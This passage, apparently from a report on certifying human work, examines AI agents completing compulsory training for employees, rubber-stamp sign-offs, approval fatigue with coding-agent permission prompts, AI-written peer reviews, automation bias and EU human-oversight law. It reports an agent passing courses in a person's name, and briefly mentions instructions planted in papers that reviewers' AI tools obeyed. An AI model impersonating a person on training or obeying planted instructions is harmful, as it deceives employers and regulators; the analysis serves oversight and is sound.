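That calculation assumes each check has an independent chance of exposing her. If the 20% of failures instead come from people who can always talk their way through, the figure falls slightly, to 46%. The bigger problem is that random selection leaves 43% of students without any check all year (0.9^8). With ten more hours, the certifier can do much better by checking every student once, on a randomly chosen piece.

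| Design | Hours | Caught after delegating all eight pieces | Caught after delegating one piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 10% of submissions at random | 40 | 49% | 8% |
| Check each student once, on a random piece | 50 | 80% | 10% |
| Check every submission | 400 | almost 100% | 80% |

A student who knows she will be checked only once can delegate freely after that check, so the certifier should always leave some chance of another. Checking only a sample of work is also a poor way to catch someone who delegates once. If a single piece of work matters as much as the nurse's yearly test, the certifier has to check or supervise everyone.

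Honest people also fail oral checks. If one in ten does, 160 checks of an entirely honest class would produce 16 failures. A failed check should therefore lead to a second conversation, as it does in Kästner's course, and not straight to a penalty. The certifier should also draw the names with a random number generator and publish the selection rule. Teachers who pick students themselves will tend to pick those they already suspect, who may be the ones writing in a second language.

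## Repairing compulsory workplace training

Few employers could supervise or question every worker on every fifteen-minute course they assign, and for many courses doing so would waste money. To decide which courses deserve the effort, an employer first has to know what it uses the completion records for.

### What employers do with completion records

Some records exist to satisfy a regulator. California, for example, requires employers with at least five staff to give them sexual harassment training every two years. If an AI agent takes the course for a warehouse manager, the employer hasn't trained her, and the number of trained staff it reports to an inspector is wrong, even though nobody in the personnel department has lied.

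Employers also produce the records in court. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, the US Supreme Court held that an employer is generally liable when a supervisor harasses a subordinate. If the harassment didn't lead to something like a dismissal or demotion, the employer can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. The city of Boca Raton couldn't use this defence in *Faragher*, partly because it had never given its harassment policy to the lifeguards and other beach staff.

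Training records help an employer prove that it took reasonable care. Gosign's *Compliance Training Agent* compiles them with proof that staff received the policy and the complaint procedure. If supervisors had AI agents take the course for them, the employer would still have that other proof, and a court might accept that it acted reasonably if it had no reason to suspect the supervisors. That will be harder to argue as more employers learn what agents can do.

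Training records can help a company defend itself when an employee pays a bribe. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent this. US law has no equivalent defence, but prosecutors can choose not to charge the company. In 2012 they prosecuted Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley executive in China, and took no action against the bank. The Justice Department noted that the bank had trained Peterson on the anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him of it at least 35 times. If software had taken those courses for him, the records would have shown that the bank assigned the training, but not that Peterson knew the rules he broke.

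A company that settles with a regulator may have to promise better training. Radical Compliance's *Using AI Agents to Cheat on Training* gives the example of a firm that failed to stop money laundering, and raises the question of what evidence regulators will accept that employees took the new courses themselves. If agents took them, the firm may have broken the settlement and sent the regulator a false report on its compliance.

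Finally, an employer that disciplines an employee may use her training record to show that she knew the rule she broke. She can weaken that evidence by saying that her agent took the course, but if the employer had forbidden delegating it, she also admits to another offence. Radical Compliance's *More on AI Agents Taking Employee Training* therefore recommends an explicit ban, along with a declaration in the course that the employee isn't using AI. An agent may tick that declaration before the employee sees it, so the employer should also state the ban in the email that assigns the course.

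### What prosecutors look for beyond completion

US prosecutors give little weight to a training completion record, even an honest one. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps them judge whether a company's efforts to prevent crime were genuine, which can affect the charges and the fine. They consider whether employees understood the compliance programme, whether the company gave tailored training to "high-risk and control employees", and how it dealt with people who failed the tests.

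In September 2024, the Department of Justice made its questions about learning more demanding. Prosecutors used to ask whether the company had tested employees on what they had learned. They now ask whether it has evaluated employees' engagement with the training and whether they learned the material. They still ask whether it has evaluated the training's effect on behaviour or operations. An agent can pass a test and spend a believable forty minutes on the training page, but it can't change how a salesperson treats a customs officer. Evidence about behaviour is therefore the hardest for agents to fake, but few employers collect it. The department calls its questions "neither a checklist nor a formula", so a company needn't have an answer to every one.

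On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance on companies' use of AI. According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors will assess whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems each did. The guidance creates no new legal duties and is mainly about AI that does a company's business. But a training record that doesn't show whether an employee or her AI agent did the training would do badly by that standard.

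*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a warning that instructions to "follow the law" don't on their own make a compliance programme effective. A prosecutor could make the same criticism of an employer that bans employees from having AI agents take their training but never checks whether they do. Prosecutors may still give credit to a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct, so an employer doesn't have to catch every course an agent completes.

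### Ethena's test of ChatGPT

In August 2025, a few weeks after ChatGPT gained an agent mode, the American training company Ethena announced that the agent could complete compliance courses on its own once an employee gave it the course's address and a simple request. HR Brew's *Are AI agents taking your employee compliance trainings?* reports that Ethena tried several vendors' courses, including its own, and called the problem "widespread". In a video that Radical Compliance describes, the agent waits for an anti-harassment film to play, answers questions about it, and corrects one answer from "no" to "yes" before submitting it.

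Ethena published few details and didn't name the other vendors or give a success rate. Its claim that the agent avoided detection means little without details of what the platforms checked for. Ethena also sells the remedies it recommends, such as courses tailored to each job. Another well-known vendor told Radical Compliance that its own courses would defeat an agent or make the attempt not worth the effort, but that vendor also has a commercial interest in saying so. Ethena's main claim is easy to believe given what agents have since done in university courses, but it doesn't show that many employees delegate their training, and in 2025 Ethena thought that few did.

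The best suggestion in Ethena's *Is your mandatory training so bad that employees are getting AI…* is to let people skip material they already know by passing a quiz first. On average, 80% of its customers' employees pass, which saves each of them 45 to 60 minutes. A company of 5,000 would save at least 3,000 hours. Ethena concedes that an agent could also pass the quiz, so an unsupervised quiz may only make it faster to delegate the training. Having all 5,000 employees take a supervised ten-minute quiz would use about 830 hours of their time, which still leaves most of the saving.

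Ethena also advises employers to watch for unusual completion patterns, such as large groups of employees who take almost exactly the same time or get perfect scores. Radical Compliance adds sudden jumps in completion rates and answers that are "uncannily similar". All of these can have innocent explanations. An unskippable video makes everyone take about the same time, an easy quiz produces perfect scores, and completions jump before every deadline. An unusual pattern is a good reason to review the course and talk to a few of the people who took it, but it is far too weak as evidence to justify disciplining anyone.

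### Auditors who cheated on their training

Audit firms have an unusually long public record of cheating on workplace tests. Investors rely on auditors to check companies' accounts honestly, so the firms train them in subjects such as independence, which includes rules against owning shares in the companies they audit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the audit board it oversees punished several firms for cheating done without AI agents.

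| Year | Firm | Penalty | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | KPMG, United States | $50 million, mainly for using stolen information about audit inspections | Shared answers and tampered with pass marks |
| 2021 | KPMG Australia | $450,000 | Shared answers |
| 2022 | EY, United States | $100 million, partly for misleading investigators | Cheated on ethics exams for accounting licences and on other courses |
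| 2024 | KPMG Netherlands | $25 million, partly for misleading investigators | Shared answers |
| 2025 | Deloitte, EY and PwC in the Netherlands | $8.5 million in total | Shared answers |

Some of KPMG's American auditors lowered the pass mark on the test server so far that they passed with less than a quarter of their answers right. A firm that checked only whether staff had completed the training would not have noticed.

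Soyoung Ho (2021) reports in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* that more than 1,100 people at KPMG Australia, including over 250 auditors, gave or received test answers between 2016 and early 2020. The audit board faulted the firm for not monitoring its tests properly. The firm disciplined 1,131 people, most of whom got cautions or written warnings. It also cut the pay of 46, including 16 partners, and two partners left.

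KPMG Australia began monitoring its tests for AI use in 2024 and found cases immediately. It identified 28 cases between July 2025 and February 2026, according to HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. One involved a partner and registered company auditor who was taking a compulsory course about AI. The course materials recommended downloading a reference manual, and the partner uploaded it to an AI tool to answer a test question. The firm detected this in August, made the partner retake the test, and took more than A$10,000 from the partner's future income.

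The partner used AI for one question, which is far less than having an agent complete the course. The rule was also odd, because KPMG's tests are open-book, so the partner could search the manual for the answer but couldn't have AI search it. An open-book test is already weak evidence that someone knows the material, and a course on AI might reasonably teach people to use AI on a manual. Still, the partner broke the firm's rule, and for an auditor that matters more than the missing knowledge, because investors need auditors who follow rules when nobody is watching.

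KPMG Australia runs more than 20,000 tests a year, so 28 cases in about seven months is roughly one test in 400. Either its staff have become much more honest since 2020, or the monitoring misses most of the cheating because software on a work laptop can't detect what someone types into a phone.

Investors would also struggle to find out about such cases. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* reports that, according to Australia's corporate regulator, audit firms don't have to report this kind of misconduct because partners are expected to report themselves to their professional body. The partner in this case did so. KPMG has said it will publish the number of AI cases with its annual results.

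### Was the training worthless anyway?

When employees use agents to complete training, many people in the compliance business blame the courses. Melanie Naranjo, who runs personnel at Ethena, told HR Brew that if a company's training were effective, employees "would actually want to take" it. On this view, a course that an agent can pass was always just a formality, and the employer should scrap it.

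Much of the criticism of compulsory workplace training is justified. Catherine Choe, who works for the chief legal officer of the software company Zendesk, told her colleagues that employees given 45 slides to read wouldn't read them, Ethena reports. But an agent's ability to complete a course doesn't show that people can do without the knowledge. Agents can also complete statistics courses, and statistics is still useful. Employees' lack of interest doesn't show it either, because people don't always want training that matters, such as a lesson on stopping a metal press. If an agent can pass the quiz, the employer knows that a pass is poor evidence of learning, but it still has to find out whether the course teaches anything useful.

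The other argument for keeping the courses is that employers need the records for legal reasons. An employer can't drop training that a law or a settlement requires, and SC Media reports that cybersecurity insurance often requires phishing training. This is a good reason to keep records, but it doesn't justify unreliable ones. If an employer keeps a useless course for legal protection and suspects that agents are taking it, opposing lawyers can use the records against the employer.

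### Does it change what people do?

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. An employer can measure the effect of training against them by sending fake ones and counting the clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Grant Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent 19,789 employees one fake email a month, using ten different emails.

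The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups of almost 4,000 each. People in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked got a short lesson on phishing. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and it was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

On average, the groups with lessons had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. The lessons made almost no difference to the click rate for the holiday message.

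One reason for the small effect is that few people received much training. Typically only about 10% of employees clicked in any month, so most of the "trained" groups hadn't seen a lesson yet. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with.

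UC San Diego Health also required everyone to take an annual security course with videos and quizzes, the kind an employee might give to an agent. People who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year. This result is less certain than the one about the lessons because the timing of the course wasn't randomized, and it can't rule out a small benefit that lasts for years. But if a course is worth repeating every year, people who have just finished it ought to do at least slightly better than those who are overdue.

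Other experiments have had similar results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that giving people lessons after they clicked on a phishing email didn't make them more resistant, and could even make them more susceptible. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But Grant Ho and colleagues point out that people who got the lessons did no better than those who only got an email warning them about the consequences of failing again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reminder.

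Proofpoint, whose lessons the San Diego hospitals used, replied that research on how people learn makes such results "predictable", which may be true but does little to defend the lessons.

These experiments suggest that an employee who delegates her annual phishing course to an AI agent probably gives up very little protection. The same may not be true of other subjects. People fall for phishing because they are busy, even when they know they shouldn't click strange links. But paying attention is not enough for a forklift driver who never learned that a truck can safely lift less when the load sits further forward.

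### How to redesign a training programme

An employer can work through its list of courses in five steps:

1. **Drop the courses that have no use.** For each course, write down the law, contract or settlement that requires it, and what employees should do differently after taking it. If there is nothing to write, abolish the course. If the course only proves that people received a policy, a delivery log will do.
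2. **Let people test out under supervision.** Those who pass skip the course, and those who fail get teaching and then a different version of the test.
3. **Watch people do dangerous work.** No quiz score should be enough to let someone operate a machine that can kill a colleague.
4. **Question a random sample later.** Earlier research that Grant Ho and colleagues review found that people's gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and in one study after a single month. A test on the day of the course can't detect this.
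5. **Measure conduct, and compare it with the conduct of people who haven't had the training yet.** In San Diego, click rates varied so much from one email to the next that a before-and-after comparison could have made useless lessons look excellent.

The supervised parts need the same adjustments for disabled staff as any exam, and employees who work far from an office can take the test on a video call with a colleague.

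### An annual anti-bribery course

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees sells medical equipment to public hospitals in several countries. Every January, all the employees take a 45-minute online course on bribery, which takes 3,750 hours in total.

Most of the company's employees will never be in a position to pay a bribe. After checking that no settlement or contract requires it to train everyone, the company could limit the training to the 600 people who sell to hospitals, hire local distributors or approve payments to them. The rest would get a one-page policy and a number to call if they see something suspicious.

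The 600 employees take a 15-minute test in a meeting room, 20 at a time, without AI. The questions describe situations they might face, such as a customs officer who offers to release a shipment for $200 in cash, or a distributor that wants its commission doubled and paid to a company in another country. Each employee writes what she would do and whom she would call. If 40% fail, those 240 people attend an hour's discussion with someone who has handled such cases, then take a second test. This takes 450 hours of employees' time, plus the time of those who run it.

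Three months later, a compliance officer phones 60 of the 600 at random and describes a new situation. If 45 of them give a good answer, the share for the whole group is probably between 64% and 86%. That range is precise enough to show whether the teaching needs work, but not to compare departments. The officer should use the answers to improve the training, not to punish anyone, because people will start preparing for the call if they can be punished for their answers.

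Bribes are too rare and too well hidden to count, so the company has to measure other conduct, such as how many payments to distributors lack a contract and how often staff ask for advice before accepting a gift. It could train a randomly chosen half of its regional offices in January and the other half in July, and compare the two groups in the months between. With only a dozen offices, the comparison would be rough. Radical Compliance also suggests comparing training results with misconduct allegations, but allegations are hard to interpret because good training may lead people to report more of what they see.

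The company should keep each employee's written answers, with the date and the name of the person who supervised the session. If a salesperson later bribes a customs officer, the company can show that she had explained in writing, under supervision, why she shouldn't. That is much better evidence against her than a record that she completed a course, and it helps the company show that its procedures were adequate.

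### A forklift course

US federal safety rules already require most of these steps for forklifts. Training must combine formal instruction, which can be an online course, with practical exercises and an evaluation of the driver at work. The employer must certify that it has trained and evaluated each driver, recording the dates and who did the training and evaluation, and must evaluate each driver again at least every three years. An agent can complete the online course, but an employer that lets someone drive with only an online certificate breaks the rules no matter who took the course, and has no evidence that the person can drive.

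The employer can't drop this course, but experienced drivers can skip much of it. The rules don't require them to repeat topics they have already covered in suitable training if an evaluation shows that they can operate the truck safely.

The evaluator should watch the trainee in the warehouse where she will work, on the kind of forklift she will drive. She checks the brakes and forks, lifts a pallet to the top rack, reverses around a blind corner and parks. The evaluator should decide beforehand which mistakes mean an automatic fail, such as reversing without looking. The evaluator should also test the theory by pointing at the top rack and asking how heavy a load the truck can lift to that height. If she can't work it out from the plate on the truck, she needs the lesson again, even if her online score was perfect.

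People drive carefully for an examiner, so a supervisor should also watch a random sample of drivers a few weeks later without warning them. To measure conduct over the year, the employer can count dented racks and broken pallets, which are harder to hide than near misses. It should record near misses too, but it can't expect drivers to report them all, partly because the rules require refresher training after a near miss.

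## Making sign-offs show real attention

When a finance manager approves a payment, her employer and its auditor rely on her having looked at that particular payment. She may be competent, honest and sitting at her own desk, and still not have looked. Testing her competence again wouldn't help, because nobody doubts that she could judge the payment if she tried. An employer can check a lasting skill by watching someone once, because a driver who can lift a pallet safely on Monday can almost certainly do it on Tuesday.

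A reviewer might approve work without reading it, or have an AI agent review and approve it in her name. Or she might read it but defer to a machine's recommendation instead of judging for herself, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In each case the system records the same name, time and decision as it would for a careful review.

### Ten thousand documents a month

In 23 US states and jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. Judges usually decided these cases on paper, relying on an affidavit from an employee of the lender, who swore that she had checked the borrower's account and knew what was owed.

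In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine for free, questioned the employee of GMAC, later Ally Financial, who had signed the papers in his case. The man said he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking them. ABA Journal put that at 1.5 minutes per document, a generous estimate, since 10,000 documents would then take 250 hours a month. The inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported in *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) that he signed 400 affidavits a day, or one every 72 seconds over eight hours without breaks.

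Other lenders worked the same way. In sworn testimony collected by the news organization ProPublica, a OneWest Bank employee described spending "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relying on a contractor to check the facts. A JPMorgan Chase employee testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". That might satisfy a duty she was allowed to delegate, but she had sworn to what she knew herself. At Wells Fargo, most signers checked only that their own names were typed correctly, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). Some held the title of vice president, which carried no duty except signing affidavits.

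The banks maintained that the flaws were procedural and that nobody had wrongly lost a home. But the inspector general found that at two of the five lenders reviewed, the amounts borrowers supposedly owed were unsupported or mathematically wrong. Those borrowers may still have been behind on their payments, but the affidavits contained errors a reader could have caught. In 2012 the five lenders agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required signers to review the evidence personally, as their affidavits had already claimed they did, and set standards for their training and supervision.

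### 1.2 seconds a claim

In many US states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had a system called PxDx that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. A computer checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said they "literally click and submit."

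Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. At two minutes per file, it would have taken her 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had found the deficiency that his doctor suspected. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor rejected the claim because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

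Cigna (2023) accused the media of misrepresenting a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and matches codes without AI or algorithms. Cigna also said that nobody is denied care, because the check happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit claims with corrected codes. It added that most patients whose claims are rejected pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them.

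These are reasonable points about how much harm the process does, but they leave open what the doctor's signature adds. Cigna says its medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", and nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. If the list of codes is sound, Cigna could apply it automatically where the law allows and tell patients that a computer found the mismatch. Where the law requires a doctor's judgement, the doctor needs enough time to review each claim.

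The courts have not yet decided whether the process was lawful. A federal judge in California let part of a class action proceed in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). In August 2026, the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a schedule under which they would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can cover all affected patients.

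### How often people say yes to a coding agent

AI agents have created a new kind of sign-off. A coding agent often asks its user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and a company's security may depend on the user considering each request. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

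A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But Anthropic also had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through, one permission request was replaced with an obviously dangerous command that wouldn't run if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

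Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring approval from both the checker and a tester would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting people all day.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with its own checker. The testers were also not risking their own files, and people might be more careful with their employer's database. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

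The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. Plans may contain more to object to than single commands do, but people probably also pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to the fiftieth request to run a routine command.

### Reviews written by a machine

A person who has an agent do the review may never see the file. The best evidence comes from peer reviews at machine-learning conferences. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four recent conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

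In November 2025 Nature reported that Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, had classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews written for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as fully AI-generated. Its detector performed well on human-written abstracts, but the company benefits from high estimates, and some of the reviewers may have read the papers and had AI turn their notes into prose. The planted instructions at ICML caught about 1% of reviews, but that figure includes only reviewers who broke a ban and whose AI followed the instruction.

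Delegated reviews also weaken the protection of having several reviewers. A conference asks three people to read a paper so that one can catch what another misses. If all three give it to the same AI model, they are likely to miss the same mistakes, and the organizers may take their agreement as a sign that the paper is good. A company that requires two managers to approve a large payment faces the same risk.

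Delegating part of a review can be harmless if the person still makes the judgement. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets Claude work on his own code without asking permission. When Claude reviews code for another team on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

### Reading the file and still following the machine

Automation bias is harder to recognize because the person has done some work. She opens the file, sees the machine's recommendation and looks for reasons to agree with it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

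| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. A hospital would not have predicted this from their qualifications alone.

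Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The experiment was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient.

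Reviewers can also fail to correct unfairness. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair.

### What the EU requires of human overseers

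The EU's AI Act names automation bias in the text of the law. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or grade students. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, as far as appropriate, to do five things:

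- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

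The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A manager who isn't allowed to overrule the system therefore doesn't qualify, however well she understands it. A manager who is given 400 cases to review each morning arguably doesn't qualify either, because the necessary support includes enough time.

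The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these requirements, citing delays in the technical standards companies need. The duties for most high-risk uses, including hiring and education, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin in August 2028. The law also weakened a separate duty to make sure that staff know enough about AI, so employers now only have to take measures to support their learning.

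The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias. The experiments support that criticism. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had been trained to question AI and still followed it, so awareness of automation bias is not enough. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and deployers may be tempted to settle for paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that some companies treat an organizational chart as proof of human oversight.

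### Can human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan compared what 41 policies from around the world expect of people with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and help governments justify using flawed systems. When something goes wrong, the frontline employee who clicked "approve" takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

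Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

Some researchers agree that oversight often fails but think it can be repaired. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer can be effective if she has the power to change the outcome, enough information about the system and the case, control over her own attention, and the right intentions. The reviewers at Cigna and the mortgage lenders lacked some of these, so their failures don't prove that better-placed people would fail too. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, suggests that institutions should assume overseers may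 be incompetent or badly motivated, and guard against this by having several people decide and by reviewing the overseers.

Another reply is that even a poor reviewer may catch an error that would ruin someone's life, and that a person refused a loan can argue with a human being. This supports giving people a proper appeal, which is different from having an employee click through every refusal beforehand.

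Green is right about the burden of proof. A company that cites human review as a safeguard ought to know how many errors its reviewers catch, which is not especially hard to measure. The replies are right that a low figure can reflect a badly designed job. If a company finds that its reviewers catch 14% of errors, it can redesign the review and measure again, or stop calling it a safeguard.

### Fewer sign-offs, with enough time for each

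The easiest improvement is to abolish sign-offs that nobody needs. For each one, the certifier should find out who relies on it and when it last changed a decision. If managers haven't rejected a single taxi receipt under $50 in three years, the company could pay these receipts automatically and audit a few. When a computer applies a fixed rule, the decision should be labeled as automated and not carry a person's signature. Claude Code's users seldom reject a command but often reject a plan, so the approval of plans is worth keeping.

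The certifier should then limit how many files one person may review. Suppose an insurance reviewer gets files of 400 words. At 250 words a minute, close to the average for adults reading English non-fiction silently, one file takes

400 / 250 = 1.6 minutes, or 96 seconds.

Reading 300 such files takes eight hours, a full workday, which leaves no time to think or look anything up. If the log shows that she approved all 300 in two hours, she spent an average of 24 seconds on each, enough to read about 100 of the 400 words.

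Such a record is evidence that she didn't read the files in full, but there can be innocent explanations. Half of each file may be standard text that she knows by heart. A blind reviewer may listen to a screen reader at well over 250 words a minute, while someone with dyslexia may need much longer than 96 seconds. The certifier should ask her about the record before drawing conclusions. Long times prove very little, because she may have left the file open while she did something else. Total times for each batch are enough, so the certifier doesn't need to record every click.

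A realistic limit includes time for the decision. If each file needs 96 seconds of reading and another 60 seconds of thought, and the reviewer can concentrate on this work for five hours a day, she can handle about 115 files:

5 × 3,600 / (96 + 60) = 115.

An employer with 300 files a day then needs three reviewers, or fewer files. It also has to stop rewarding speed. A later ProPublica story, reposted by the physicians' group PNHP, describes dashboards at Cigna that allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former medical director there, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes.

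### Making the reviewer commit herself

When a machine also assesses the file, the reviewer should record her own judgement before she sees its answer. She might write "reject, because the invoice is for 40 beds and the order was for 14". The software then shows its recommendation, and she can change her decision if she explains why. The record shows how often she changes her decision after seeing the recommendation, and whether the machine was right in those cases.

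Some evidence suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI advice with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. A company may therefore lose some of the benefit of independent judgment in cases where the AI is right. Deciding first makes most sense where the relying party wants a second opinion that is independent of the AI's.

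The reviewer should also give a reason that fits only this case. "Reviewed and found satisfactory" could be written about any file, so it isn't evidence that she read this one. Naming the figure or clause the decision depended on is better evidence, and it gives anyone appealing the decision a specific point to dispute.

The certifier should ask for a short reason for both approvals and rejections, or for reasons on a random sample of both. If only rejections need a reason, approving is always less work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar imbalance in an experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions from AI. When people had to correct every error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions.

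Finally, a second person should review a random sample of files without seeing the first decision. If she knows that a colleague has approved a file, she will tend to approve it too. When the two disagree, someone senior should decide who was right, since the second reviewer also makes mistakes. A sample of 50 files a month is enough to find a reviewer who regularly approves things she shouldn't, but if only 2% of files have an error, the sample will contain just one of them on average.

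### False guns in real suitcases

Airports face an extreme version of this problem. A screener may look at X-ray images of bags for years without seeing a bomb, so her employer can't judge her by the bombs she finds. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then notifies the screener that she caught or missed an artificial threat, and records the result.

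The rarity of real threats also makes them harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more when targets were rare. In another experiment, published in 2007, people caught more of the rare targets when given short bursts of images with many targets, along with feedback on their mistakes.

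So false threats probably keep screeners alert as well as measuring their performance, but it is hard to prove that they help screeners find real bombs. They also test only part of the job. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those failures involved searches of people, which an image inserted into a bag's X-ray can't test.

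Under EU rules, airport screeners should also normally review X-ray images of cabin bags for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes off. Hardly any offices where people check hundreds of files a day have a similar rule.

### Measuring a reviewer with seeded errors

An office can copy the airports by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among its real files. For an insurance reviewer, these might be a treatment date before the policy began, a bill for the wrong patient, or a machine's recommendation that contradicts the medical notes. The errors should resemble those the office has found in real files, because reviewers who catch only absurd mistakes would otherwise score well. The software must remove each seeded file before anyone acts on it, so that no patient or supplier gets a false decision.

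Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 60 seeded errors over three months. Her estimated catch rate is 45/60, or 75%. Sixty errors are too few to give an exact rate, and a standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

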